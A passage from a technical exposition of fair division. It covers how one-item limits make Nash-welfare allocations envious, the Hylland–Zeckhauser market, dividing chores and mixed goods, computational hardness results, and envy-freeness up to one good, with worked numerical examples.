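So far, a person could receive any bundle of the available goods. But a student usually gets one room, and a doctor one post. With limits like these, maximising Nash welfare can produce envy even when utilities are linear.

Suppose Ann and Bob share a large room and a small room for a year. Each must always have exactly one room, so they can divide the large room only by swapping during the year. Ann values a year in the large room at 1 and a year in the small one at 0, while Bob values them at 2 and 1. If Ann has the large room for a fraction *x* of the year, her utility is *x* and Bob's is 2(1 − *x*) + *x*, or 2 − *x*. The Nash rule maximises the product *x*(2 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 1, so Ann gets the large room all year. Bob envies her because he values her share at 2 and his own at 1.

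Without the limit, one person could have both rooms at once. The Nash rule would then give Ann the large room for nine months, and Bob the large room for three months and the small room all year. Bob would value either share at 1.5, and Ann would value her own at 0.75 and Bob's at 0.25, so neither would envy the other.

Under the limit, Bob is in the small room whenever he is not in the large one. His utility is therefore 1 plus the fraction of the year he spends in the large room, and we have already seen that the Nash rule treats people badly if their utility starts at 1 instead of 0. Adding the same amount to both of Bob's values does not change which permitted shares he prefers, but it changes the result:

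| Bob's values for the large and small rooms | Ann's share of the large room | Ann's share relative to Bob's own, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 3/4 | 1.67 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 11 and 10 | 1 | 1.1 |

We could try to prevent this by subtracting the value of each person's worst room from their value for every room. That works with two rooms but not with three. Suppose Carol joins and a third room is added. Carol values only the third room, at 1, while Ann and Bob value it at 0. Everyone's worst room is now worth 0, so subtracting its value changes nothing, and the Nash rule still gives Ann the large room and Bob the small one.

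### Shares as probabilities

Many items, unlike rooms, cannot be shared over time. If each of *n* people must get one of *n* indivisible items, we can read the fractions as probabilities, so half of an item means a 50% chance of getting it. Economists call this problem *random assignment*. A person's linear utility is then their expected value from the lottery.

Drawing a winner separately for each item could give one person two items and another none. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that if each person's probabilities add up to 1, and so do each item's, some lottery over assignments that give each person exactly one item produces exactly those probabilities. For example, suppose Ann should have an even chance of rooms 1 and 2, Bob of rooms 1 and 3, and Carol of rooms 2 and 3. A single coin toss can achieve this if heads gives Ann room 1, Bob room 3 and Carol room 2, and tails gives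 Ann room 2, Bob room 1 and Carol room 3.

A lottery is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's probabilities to their own. People may still envy each other after the draw, since somebody has to get the worst room.

### The Hylland–Zeckhauser market

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed an equal-income market for this problem. Everyone has one token and buys probabilities at common prices, but each person's probabilities must add up to 1. Everyone buys the best bundle they can afford under this limit, choosing the cheapest if several are equally good.

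Such an equilibrium always exists. It is envy-free because Ann could have bought Bob's bundle. It is also efficient, by the earlier argument about costs. That argument only works if no equally good bundle costs less than the one a person has, which is why people must choose the cheapest of their best bundles.

In the two-room example, if the large room costs two tokens and the small one is free, Ann and Bob each buy the large room for half the year and take the small one for the rest. This is the only envy-free division, because both prefer the large room and whoever had less time in it would envy the other. Ann's utility is 0.5 and Bob's is 1.5, so the product is 0.75, compared with 1 under the Nash rule.

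Without the limit, the Nash rule and the equal-income market give the same result. Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani (2021), in *Combinatorial Algorithms for Matching Markets via Nash Bargaining*, show why they part ways. Each person's limit adds a multiplier $q_i$ to the Nash-welfare maximisation, and the condition on rates becomes

$$\frac{v_{ig}}{u_i} \le p_g + q_i \quad \text{for every item } g, \text{ with equality if } x_{ig} > 0.$$

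The multiplier works like a personal surcharge on every item. In the example, the large room has a price of 1 and the small room a price of 0. Ann pays no surcharge, but Bob pays 1 on either room. Each spends one token, but Ann's share costs her 1 and would cost Bob 2. The equal-budget argument fails because Ann and Bob face different prices.

The surcharges also limit the envy. Multiplying the condition by *k*'s probabilities and adding up over items gives

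$$\frac{u_i(x_k)}{u_i(x_i)} \le \sum_g p_g\,x_{kg} + q_i = 1 + q_i - q_k,$$

because *k*'s bundle costs one token including *k*'s own surcharge. People can therefore envy only those with a lower surcharge. Prices are never negative, so no surcharge is above 1, and nobody values another person's share at more than twice their own.

### The swap argument

Tröbst and Vazirani (2025), in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets*, prove the factor of two without prices. Suppose Bob values Ann's bundle at *r* times his own, and let the two swap bundles with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Everyone still gets exactly one item. Bob's utility grows by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon(r - 1)$, and Ann keeps at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of hers. The product of all utilities therefore changes by a factor of at least

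$$(1 - \varepsilon)\big(1 + \varepsilon(r - 1)\big) = 1 + \varepsilon(r - 2) - \varepsilon^2(r - 1).$$

If *r* were greater than 2, this would be greater than 1 for a small enough $\varepsilon$, and the original lottery would not have the largest product. So the Nash rule is 2-envy-free, and the example with two rooms shows that the factor cannot be lower.

Because of the limit, Bob can accept a slice of Ann's bundle only if he gives up an equal slice of his own, and he loses 1% of his utility for every 1% of his bundle that he gives up. Without the limit, he could accept the slice and keep everything he had.

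The argument leaves out any value Ann gets from Bob's slice. Suppose Ann values Bob's bundle at *s* times her own. Including her gain then shows that *r* + *s* is at most 2, so Bob can value Ann's bundle at twice his own only if she places no value on his, as with the small room.

Panageas and colleagues also prove that everyone gets at least half of what an equal split would give them. As with diminishing returns, an equal split can be worth up to 2 − 1/*n* times a person's own share, but no more. Bob is at this limit because he gets 1 from the small room and would get 1.5 from an equal split, so the Nash rule is no longer proportional.

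Bob can remove the envy by reporting values of 1 and 0, as if he had no use for the small room. The rule then splits both rooms equally, and his true utility rises to 1.5. Tröbst and Vazirani extend this example to *n* people with one poor room and *n* − 1 good ones. One person values a good room at 2 and the poor one at 1, and the others value them at 1 and 0. If that person reports honestly, they get the poor room and a utility of 1, but copying the others' report raises their utility to 2 − 1/*n*. Tröbst and Vazirani prove that the bound of 2 on what a liar can gain still holds under the one-item limit.

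### Finding an envy-free and efficient lottery

The Hylland–Zeckhauser market would avoid this envy, but Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard. An exact equilibrium may also involve irrational probabilities. Some other envy-free and efficient lottery might be easier to find, since the market produces only some of them.

When the values are rational, there is always an efficient, envy-free lottery with rational probabilities. Tröbst and Vazirani prove this using the fact that every efficient lottery maximises some weighted sum of utilities. A Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibrium is efficient and envy-free, so it maximises such a sum among the envy-free lotteries. These lotteries form a shape with flat sides, so the same maximum is also reached at a corner, where the probabilities are rational. The lottery at that corner has the same weighted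 sum as the equilibrium, so it is efficient too.

This does not help us find the equilibrium, because we cannot know the weights without it. Tröbst and Vazirani's main result is that finding any envy-free and efficient lottery is PPAD-hard.

The proof turns a Hylland–Zeckhauser market into a larger problem whose envy-free and efficient lotteries are all close to market equilibria. The larger problem has many copies of every person and item. It also has a few highly desirable items, which ensure that nobody gets everything they want, and chains of extra people whose values change in tiny steps from one original person's to another's.

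Any efficient lottery in this problem is what people would buy at some prices with some possibly unequal budgets. Neighbours in a chain have almost the same tastes, so if their budgets were clearly different, the poorer would envy the richer. This is also the idea behind Varian's theorem about large populations with varied tastes.

Neighbours' budgets can differ only where the set of items worth buying changes. With linear utilities and *n* types of item, this happens at most about 2*n*² times in a chain, however small the steps are. Small differences between neighbours therefore cannot add up to a large one over a long chain, so all the budgets must be nearly equal. Averaging over the copies then gives an approximate equilibrium of the original market, so a fast method for the larger problem would also find such an equilibrium quickly.

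Maximising Nash welfare is still a convex problem under these limits. Panageas and colleagues give algorithms for it with proven running times, and report that earlier software solved problems with 2,000 people within an hour. So we can quickly find an efficient lottery that is 2-envy-free, up to a small numerical error. Tröbst and Vazirani leave open whether a fast method could guarantee both efficiency and an envy factor below two.

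### When every item is either acceptable or not

Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, prove that the Nash rule with the one-item limit is still envy-free when people value each item at either 1 or 0. They also prove that each person then gets the same utility as in the Hylland–Zeckhauser market.

The surcharges explain why. Someone who is certain to get an acceptable item has a utility of 1 and cannot envy anyone. Anyone else has some chance of getting an item they value at 0. For that item, the condition on rates becomes $p_g + q_i = 0$, so their surcharge is zero. People with no surcharge envy nobody.

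Aziz and Brown also describe a way to find the lottery without maximising anything directly. We find the group of people with the fewest acceptable items per head, divide those items equally among them, remove the group and its items, and repeat. Suppose Ann and Bob accept only room 1, while Carol accepts rooms 1 and 2. Ann and Bob have half an acceptable room each, so they split room 1. Carol then gets room 2, and Ann and Bob split room 3, which neither accepts. In the market, room 1 costs two tokens and room 3 is free.

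The same method works when each person has any two values, such as Bob's 2 and 1, if we first replace the higher value with 1 and the lower with 0. Unlike the Nash rule, the Hylland–Zeckhauser market makes this correction automatically, because adding a constant to someone's values does not change which one-item bundle they prefer. Aziz and Brown give the example of one person with values 3 and 2 and another with values 1 and 0, which is the fourth row of the table above.

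They also show that the wrong correction can create envy. One common version of Nash bargaining multiplies people's gains over an equal split instead of their utilities. Suppose there are five people and five items:

| | Acceptable items | Utility from an equal split | Utility under this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Person 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Persons 3 and 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
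| Person 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first four people share two items, and each gains 0.25 over their starting point. Person 2 needs 55% of item 1 and 10% of item 2 to gain that much. This leaves person 1 with only 45% of item 1, so person 1 envies person 2. The ordinary Nash rule gives each of the four a utility of 0.5, and nobody envies anyone. Person 2 does better when gains are measured from a starting point because accepting more items raises that person's starting point.

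### Limits that differ from person to person

The swap argument requires that any two people be allowed to hold each other's bundles. This may not be so if their limits differ. Suppose the goods are two paid jobs, and Ann and Bob have a day each to work on them. They can divide a job in any proportion and share the pay in the same proportion:

| | Pay | Time Ann needs | Time Bob needs |
|---|---|---|---|
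| Job 1 | 1 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Job 2 | 0.5 | 1 day | 8 days |

These numbers come from *Guaranteeing Envy-Freeness under Generalized Assignment Constraints* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2023), which lets each good have a different size for each person and limits the total size each person may receive. Ann might not have room for all of Bob's bundle, so the paper compares her bundle only with the parts of his that she could hold. An allocation is *feasibly envy-free* if each person values her own bundle at least as much as any part of another person's bundle, or of the unallocated goods, that fits within her limit.

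The Nash rule gives Ann 1/30 of job 1 and 29/30 of job 2, which pays 0.52. Bob gets 29/30 of job 1 and 1/240 of job 2, which pays 0.97. Ann envies Bob because she could do all of his work in a day and earn 1.875 times as much as she does now. Ann's work would take Bob almost eight days, so he could not do it in one.

Moving a little of job 1 from Bob to Ann would not raise the product. Ann would have to give up an equal amount of job 2, so an extra 1% of job 1 would raise her pay by only 0.005. Bob would lose 0.01 and could earn only about 0.0006 by spending the freed time on job 2. Relative to what each of them has, Ann's gain equals Bob's loss.

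The factor-two theorem for concave utilities still limits feasible envy, because the most value a person can take from a bundle without exceeding their limit is a concave utility. Barman and colleagues prove that a feasibly envy-free allocation exists for any sizes and limits, and that a fast algorithm can find one.

The algorithm ranks each person's goods by value per unit of size. It looks for an allocation in which each person fills their limit with their highest-ranked goods, down to a cut-off. Each person must have at least as much as anyone else of every good above their cut-off, and none of those goods may be left over. Ann's limit is already full, so to take something Bob has more of, she would have to give up part of her bundle. This would replace goods at or above her cut-off with goods at or below it, so she could not gain.

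In the example, Ann and Bob each get half of job 1 and spend the rest of the day on job 2. Ann completes half of job 2 and earns 0.75 in total, while Bob completes a sixteenth of it and earns 0.53. With equal budgets, they would each choose the work they were given if job 1 cost two tokens and job 2 were free. Common prices and equal budgets still prevent envy when people have different limits, because each person could afford whichever part of another's bundle fits within their own limits.

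### When both sides have preferences

Limits also cause envy when people are matched with each other instead of receiving goods. Suppose ten trainees divide their time among ten firms, with one trainee at each firm at any moment. Firms have preferences too, and the Nash rule maximises the product of all twenty utilities.

In an example from Tröbst and Vazirani, Ann and Bob both want to work only at firm 1, which does not mind whom it gets. The other nine firms want only Ann, and the other eight trainees do not mind where they go. If Ann spends a fraction *z* of her time at the nine firms, each of them gets *z*/9. Ann has 1 − *z* of the time at firm 1, which leaves *z* for Bob. The product is therefore proportional to

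$$(1 - z)\,z\,z^9,$$

which is largest when *z* is 10/11. Ann gets 1/11 of the time at firm 1 and Bob gets 10/11, so she values his share at ten times her own. With *n* trainees and *n* firms, the factor is *n*. Swapping Ann and Bob's places with a small probability would help Ann far more than it would hurt Bob, but it would also hurt nine firms.

No rule can be both efficient and envy-free in this example. The nine firms will envy firm 1 if it has Ann for more than a tenth of the time. To avoid envy between Ann and Bob, Bob must then spend at most a tenth of the time there too. Trainees who do not mind where they work fill the rest of the time at firm 1, so Bob could trade places with them and gain without hurting anyone. Tröbst and Vazirani prove that this conflict can arise with only three people on each side, even if both members of every pair value each other equally. Earlier work had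 shown that it cannot arise if each pair is acceptable to both members or to neither.

They therefore propose a weaker test, in which Ann's envy of Bob's place at a firm counts only if that firm likes her at least as much as it likes him. Some allocation always passes this test and cannot be improved on for everyone at once. In the example, Ann and Bob could each spend half of their time at firm 1. The other firms would still envy firm 1 for having Ann so often, but this would not count, because she prefers firm 1. The Nash rule fails even this weaker test by a factor of *n*, since firm 1 likes Ann as much as it likes Bob.

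### Ruling out envy directly

When only one side has preferences, we can require the absence of envy and then maximise Nash welfare among the lotteries that remain. With linear utilities, this adds one linear condition for each ordered pair of people:

$$\sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{ig} \ge \sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{kg}.$$

The problem is still convex, so we can solve it quickly to any precision. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) shows that the extra conditions lower the maximum geometric mean of utilities by at most a factor of $e^{1/e}$, or about 1.44.

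The proof requires a Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibrium to exist, but does not require computing it. The price argument for diminishing returns still works, because anyone who buys only a fraction of a permitted bundle stays within the limit. The equilibrium therefore achieves at least 69% of the largest Nash welfare. It is also envy-free, so the best envy-free lottery does at least as well.

For Ann and Bob, the extra conditions force an equal split of both rooms, and the geometric mean falls from 1 to 0.87. That split is efficient, but the method cannot always give an efficient result unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved quickly. The bound still guarantees that no other lottery could raise everyone's utility by more than 44%.

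The probabilistic serial rule, in which people consume their favourite remaining item at equal speeds, is simpler and also envy-free. But it uses only people's rankings, and its guarantee is weaker. The same paper proves that its geometric mean can be lower than the maximum by a factor of at most $\ln n + 1$, which is about 5.6 for a hundred people. In one of its examples, three people all rank three items in the same order:

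| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Carol | 1 | 2.9 | 3 |

The probabilistic serial rule gives everyone a third of each item, so Ann, Bob and Carol get utilities of 1.7, 1.7 and 2.3. The Nash rule gives Carol item 2 and splits the other two items equally between Ann and Bob, which raises the utilities to 2, 2 and 2.9. This allocation is envy-free, so requiring envy-freeness would not lower Nash welfare here.

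This method needs linear utilities. With diminishing returns, a mixture of two envy-free allocations may not be envy-free, so the problem is no longer convex. For ordinary divisible goods with concave utilities and no limits on what each person may receive, the paper gives another algorithm that allows a small amount of envy, say 1%, and achieves about half the maximum Nash welfare.

That algorithm starts from the Nash allocation and gives each person a piece of one of its bundles. People then exchange their pieces for parts of what is left over whenever they would gain more than 1%. When these exchanges stop, the original bundles are in at most two pieces each, on average, and nobody values any piece at much more than what they have. These two facts give the half. The algorithm then hands out the leftovers by repeatedly giving more to someone whom nobody envies. This step would not work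 with a one-item limit, because that person might already have a full unit.

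## Items that some people dislike

An item is a *bad* for anyone who would rather have less of it. Housemates divide bads when they share out the cleaning, and partners who close a business divide its debts as well as its assets. Bads cannot be left over, because somebody has to do all the cleaning. The same item can be a good for one person and a bad for another, like a class that one teacher enjoys and another dreads.

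Suppose Ann and Bob share three chores, which they can split in any proportion. The numbers are *burdens*, and a higher burden is worse:

| | Cleaning | Cooking | Walking the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 1 |

### Three formulas that fail

Minimising the product of burdens can leave one person with all the work. The product is zero whenever one person does nothing, so the rule allows Ann to do all three chores and Bob none.

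Maximising the product is no better. The product is largest, at 9, when Ann cooks and Bob does everything else. Each then has a burden of 3, but Bob's chores would be a burden of only 2 to Ann, and Ann's would be a burden of only 1 to Bob. They therefore envy each other and would both gain by swapping.

We could also turn chores into goods by dividing exemptions from them. Doing a quarter of the cleaning is the same as having three quarters of an exemption from it. But as Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain, *n* people would have *n* − 1 exemptions from each chore to share, and nobody can use more than one. With limits like this, maximising Nash welfare can leave some people envious.

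With two people there is only one exemption per chore, so the limit has no effect and the Nash rule for exemptions is envy-free. With three people it may not be. Suppose cleaning and cooking are each a burden of 1 to Ann, while Bob and Carol mind only cleaning, also at 1. Bob does the cooking. Ann's exemptions are worth 2 minus her fraction of the cleaning, and Bob's and Carol's are worth 1 minus theirs. The product is largest when all three values equal 1, so Ann does all the cleaning. She envies Carol, who does nothing. Ann is given all the cleaning only because she also dislikes cooking, which Bob would do anyway.

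### Equal earnings

The market approach extends to chores more easily. Each chore has a wage, and each person must earn one token by choosing the least burdensome chores that pay that amount. In equilibrium, people's choices add up to exactly the chores that need doing. Ann doesn't envy Bob because his chores also pay one token, so she could have chosen them.

If each of the three chores pays two thirds of a token, Ann can do the cleaning, Bob can do the cooking, and they can split the dog walking equally. Each has a burden of 1.5. Bob's share would be a burden of 3.5 to Ann, and Ann's would be 2.5 to Bob, so neither envies the other.

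But other wages work too:

| Wages for cleaning, cooking, walking | Ann does | Ann's burden | Bob's burden | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/2 | Cleaning | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | Cleaning, half the walking | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1/2, 1, 1/2 | Cleaning, all the walking | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/5, 6/5, 2/5 | Cleaning, all the walking, a sixth of the cooking | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

All four equilibria are efficient and envy-free. Ann's burden is two and a half times as large in the last as in the first.

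### Critical points

The last column shows how the equilibria relate to the product. The *efficient frontier* consists of the pairs of burdens at which neither person can do better without the other doing worse. At one end, Bob does everything and the product is zero. Moving towards the other end, where Ann does everything, the product climbs to 2, levels off for an instant, rises to a peak of 2.25, dips to 2, rises to a second peak of 2.08 and falls back to zero. The equilibria are the *critical points* of the product on the frontier, where it peaks, bottoms out or levels off.

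For any number of people, write $D_i$ for person *i*'s burden in an efficient division and $D_i'$ for their burden in some other division. The first division is a critical point if, whatever the other one is,

$$\sum_i \frac{D_i'}{D_i} \ge n.$$

If we switch from an equilibrium to any other division, the percentage cuts in some people's burdens add up to no more than the percentage increases in other people's. This is because chores that pay *c* tokens are at least *c* times as burdensome to a person as the chores they do at the equilibrium, and all the chores together pay *n* tokens.

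For goods, the average ratio is at most 1. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the equilibrium has the largest product. For burdens, the average ratio is at least 1, so the geometric mean can be above or below 1. An equilibrium may therefore have a larger or smaller product than nearby allocations, and there can be several equilibria.

### The theorem for mixed items

Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved in 2017 how this fits together when the stock may contain goods, bads and items on which people disagree. They assume that utilities are continuous, concave and homogeneous of degree one, but more of an item may now lower a person's utility. An empty share is worth zero. There are three cases:

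- **Everyone who can gain may gain at once.** Some division gives a positive utility to each person who would like some share of the stock, and zero to everyone else. The equal-income equilibria are then the divisions with the largest product of utilities among those who can gain. Each person's utility is the same in all of them.
- **Everyone must lose.** No division leaves everybody at zero or above. Every equilibrium then gives everyone a negative utility, and the equilibria are the critical points of the product of burdens on the part of the efficient frontier where everyone loses.
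- **The stock is worth nothing on balance.** Some division leaves everyone at exactly zero, but nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Everyone's equilibrium utility is zero.

No other cases are possible. If one person can gain without anyone losing, that person can share the gain with everyone else who could benefit, which is the first case. Dividing the stock therefore leaves either nobody worse off or everybody worse off.

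In the market behind the theorem, an item has a positive price if at least one person likes it, and a negative price, or wage, if everyone dislikes it. Everyone has a budget of one token in the theorem's first case, minus one in the second and zero in the third. If several of the bundles a person can afford are equally good and better than the rest, the person must choose the cheapest of them, as in the Hylland–Zeckhauser market. All the equilibria are envy-free.

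An item that Ann likes and Bob dislikes is easy to handle. An efficient division gives none of it to Bob, and the equilibrium would be the same if he were indifferent to it. *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) concludes that problems that mix goods and bads reduce to a variant of either an all-goods or an all-bads problem.

### From a pleasure to a chore

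Bogomolnaia and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the numbers we have been using for Ann and Bob. Cleaning and cooking stay as they were, but the value of walking the dog changes, always by the same amount for both people:

| Value of the walking | Case | Equilibrium utilities for Ann and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Both gain | (1, 1) |
| 3 | Both gain | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | Zero | (0, 0) |
| 1 | Both lose | (−0.5, −0.5) |
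| 0 | Both lose | (−0.75, −1.5), (−1, −1), (−2, −0.67) |
| −1 | Both lose | (−1, −2), (−1.5, −1.5), (−2, −1), (−2.5, −0.83) |
| −2 | Both lose | (−2, −2), (−3, −1) |
| −3 | Both lose | (−2.5, −2.5) |

When the walking is worth 4, it costs four tokens, and cleaning and cooking pay one token each. Ann cleans and Bob cooks. Each then has two tokens, one they started with and one they earned, and uses them to buy half the walking.

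When the walking is worth 1, both people lose but there is still only one equilibrium. Extra equilibria appear once the walking is worth nothing, and disappear again when it becomes unpleasant enough. With two people, the number of equilibria is almost always odd. The even numbers here are coincidences that occur when one equilibrium lies exactly at a corner of the frontier. If the value of the walking were very slightly above −1, there would be five equilibria, and if it were slightly below, there would be three.

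### How many equilibria there can be

With two people and *m* bads, there are at most 2*m* − 1 different lists of equilibrium utilities. With more people, the number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of people or the number of bads, whichever is smaller.

In one family of examples, *n* people share *n* − 1 chores. All but one of them are specialists, each with a different chore that is a burden of 1 to them, while every other chore is a burden of 3. The last person is a generalist, for whom each chore is a burden of 1. For every non-empty group of *q* chores, there is an equilibrium in which the generalist does 1/(*q* + 1) of each chore in the group, the specialists in those chores do the rest of them, and the other specialists do their own chores alone. Ten people therefore have at least 511 equilibria. The generalist's burden ranges from 0.5, when they help with a single chore,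 to 0.9, when they help with all nine.

All of these are efficient and envy-free, so neither test helps to choose among them. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest taking the efficient division with the largest product of burdens. This division is always an equilibrium, and the list of utilities it gives is almost always unique. For the three chores in our first table, it is the division with burdens of 1.5 each.

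### Small changes, large jumps

This choice can be very sensitive to what people report. Suppose cleaning is a burden of 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob, cooking is a burden of 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and there are no other chores. Two divisions tie for the largest product of burdens on the frontier, 1.125. In the first, Ann does three quarters of the cleaning and no cooking, for a burden of 0.75. In the second, she does all the cleaning and a quarter of the cooking, for a burden of 1.5. The rule picks the first division if Ann reports a burden for cooking very slightly below 2, and the second if she reports one very slightly above 2.

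With two people, other efficient and envy-free rules avoid such jumps. With four or more people and at least two bads, none does. (The paper's introduction says three or more people, but the proof covers four or more.) An example with two chores shows why:

| | Cleaning | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 5 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 |
| Carol | 4 | 1 |
| Dan | 5 | 1 |

The efficient and envy-free divisions fall into three groups. In the first, Ann does all the cleaning and between 6% and 10% of the cooking, and the other three split the rest of the cooking equally. The second includes the division in which Ann and Bob share the cleaning equally and Carol and Dan share the cooking equally, along with some in which Bob or Carol does a bit of both. The third is the mirror image of the first, with Dan doing all the cooking. Any gradual move from one group to another passes through divisions that are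 wasteful or leave envy.

If Carol and Dan gradually change their minds about cleaning until they too prefer it to cooking, though less strongly than Ann and Bob do, the second and third groups disappear and the first stays unchanged. A rule that started in the second or third group must therefore jump. A rule that started in the first group must jump if Ann and Bob gradually change their minds about cooking instead, because then only the third group remains.

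The egalitarian rule gives each person the same percentage of the burden they would bear if they did everything. Its allocation never jumps and is easy to compute. But here it gives Ann 6/11 of the cleaning and Bob 5/11, so Ann envies Bob. Her share is larger because she dislikes cooking more than he does, even though neither of them cooks.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues nevertheless consider the egalitarian rule more practical for dividing bads. I think this is true only for people who can accept some envy.

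It also has no counterpart for mixed items. Suppose Ann values one item at 1 and another at −2, and Bob values them at −2 and 1. The only efficient division gives each the item they like, for a utility of 1. But each values the two items together at −1, and no positive percentage of −1 equals 1. The Nash rule still works here and gives each a utility of 1.

### When less work makes someone worse off

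With goods and linear utilities, adding more goods never makes anyone worse off under the Nash rule. The equivalent property for bads is that reducing the amount of work never makes anyone worse off. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no efficient rule that selects a single list of utilities can have this property and also guarantee that nobody bears a greater burden than under an equal split.

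Suppose cleaning is a burden of 1 to Ann and 4 to Bob, and cooking is a burden of 4 to Ann and 1 to Bob. If Ann cleans and Bob cooks, each has a burden of 1. That division is efficient, so under any efficient rule at least one of them has a burden of 1 or less. Say it is Ann.

Now eight ninths of the cleaning disappears. Bob would have a burden of 13/18 under an equal split of what remains, so he can't be made to do more than 13/18 of the cooking. Ann must do at least the other 5/18, which is a burden of 10/9 to her, so she is worse off even though there is less to do. If Bob was the one with a burden of 1 or less, removing most of the cooking instead hurts him in the same way.

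### Finding an equilibrium

For goods with linear utilities, fast algorithms find an exact equilibrium. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one for chores is as hard as any problem in CLS. CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS, the class of searches for a solution that no small step can improve. Researchers doubt that fast algorithms exist for the hardest problems in CLS, and some standard assumptions in cryptography imply that none do. The theorem covers markets in which people may have to earn different amounts.

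The proof uses the link with critical points. Liu and colleagues start from a problem known to be hard, which is to find a point where a quadratic function of several variables has no direction of improvement within a box. They then construct a chore market in which any equilibrium wages give an approximate solution to that problem.

If either the number of people or the number of chores is fixed, an exact equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) credits Garg and McGlaughlin with extending this result to mixtures of goods and chores. Approximate equilibria can also be found, in time that grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

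### One task each

Suppose finally that everyone must do exactly one task's worth of work, with fractions again standing for probabilities. Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2024), in *Matching Markets with Chores*, point out that the Hylland–Zeckhauser market works here unchanged. We can make each person's values positive by adding a constant, which doesn't affect the market, and then treat the tasks as goods. Equilibria are still hard to compute.

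For goods with this limit, the Nash rule is a fast alternative that keeps envy within a factor of two. Adding a constant to every value does not make this guarantee useful for chores. If values lie between 0 and 1 and we add 100 to each, nobody can value another share at more than 1.01 times their own, so every division meets the guarantee.

Garg and colleagues therefore try both ways of using the product of burdens directly. In each example, Ann and Bob agree on which task is worse:

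| | Ann: easy task, hard task | Bob: easy task, hard task | Who does the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest product | 1, 100 | 0, 1 | Ann |
| Largest product among efficient divisions | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | Bob |

In the first example, giving Ann the hard task leaves Bob with no burden, so the product is zero. Ann has a burden of 100 but would have a burden of 1 with Bob's share. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes her envy as large as we like.

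In the second, every division is efficient, because any change that helps one person hurts the other. If Ann does a fraction *t* of the hard task, the product is (1 + *t*)(1 − *t*), which is largest when *t* is zero. Bob therefore does all of the hard task. His burden is 1 and would be zero in Ann's place, so no constant factor can bound his envy. Without the one-task limit, Bob would do the easy task, which is no burden to him, they would split the hard one equally, and neither would envy the other.

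In the swap argument for goods, each person values the other's bundle at some multiple of their own, and the two multiples add up to at most 2. The multiples of burdens in the second example also add up to 2, because Ann would find Bob's task twice as bad as her own and Bob would find hers no burden. Envy over goods means a large multiple, which the bound on the sum limits, but envy over chores means a small one, which can fall to zero.

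If there are only two types of people, Garg and colleagues can quickly find an efficient and envy-free lottery by maximising the sum of utilities subject to no envy. The result is efficient because any change that improved it for both types would make each type's bundle less attractive to the other. Such a change would create no envy and would raise the sum, which is already at its maximum. For more types, they leave open whether a fast algorithm can find a lottery over chores that is even approximately fair and efficient.

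## Indivisible items: results that rely on the divisible case

The proofs that the Nash rule prevents envy depend on moving a small part of one person's share to another. If Ann and Bob inherit a single painting that both want, they can't divide it, so one of them gets the painting and the other is envious, whatever rule they use.

Researchers therefore use a weaker test. An allocation is *envy-free up to one good*, or EF1, if removing some single item from Bob's bundle would end any envy Ann has of him, and likewise for every other pair. Allocating the painting satisfies EF1 whoever gets it.

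In a variant of the earlier example, Ann and Bob still both mainly want fuel, but the fuel comes in two sealed canisters and only one person can have the machine that day. Ann values each canister at 4.5 and the day with the machine at 1, while Bob values each canister at 3.75 and the day at 2.5.

| Ann gets | Bob gets | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both canisters | The day | 9 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
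| One canister | One canister and the day | 4.5 | 6.25 | 28.1 |
| One canister and the day | One canister | 5.5 | 3.75 | 20.6 |

The Nash rule selects the second row. Ann envies Bob because she values his bundle at 5.5 and her own at 4.5, but without the day, his bundle would also be worth 4.5 to her. The first row has the largest sum of utilities but fails the test, because even one of Ann's canisters is worth more to Bob than his day.

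EF1 is easy to achieve on its own. If people take turns picking their favourite remaining item, each of Ann's picks is at least as good to her as Bob's next one, so she can envy him only for an item he picked before her first turn. But the result can be inefficient, because turn-taking gives everyone almost the same number of items and some people might gladly swap one item for several. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the Nash rule is both EF1 and efficient when values are additive.

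### Moving a whole item

In the second row of the table, moving one canister from Bob to Ann would double Ann's utility and cut Bob's by 60%, lowering the product of their utilities from 28.1 to 22.5. If they could open the canister, moving a little of its fuel to Ann would raise the product.

The proof that such envy never exceeds one item is by contradiction. Suppose an allocation has the largest product, the product is above zero, and person *i* would still envy person *k* if we removed any one item from *k*'s bundle. Among the items there that *i* values, choose the item *g* with the smallest ratio $v_{kg}/v_{ig}$, which costs *k* the least for each unit of value it would bring *i*. The smallest ratio cannot exceed the ratio of the totals, so

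$$\frac{v_{kg}}{v_{ig}} \le \frac{u_k}{u_i(x_k)}.$$

Since *i* would envy *k* even without *g*, we also have

$$u_i + v_{ig} < u_i(x_k).$$

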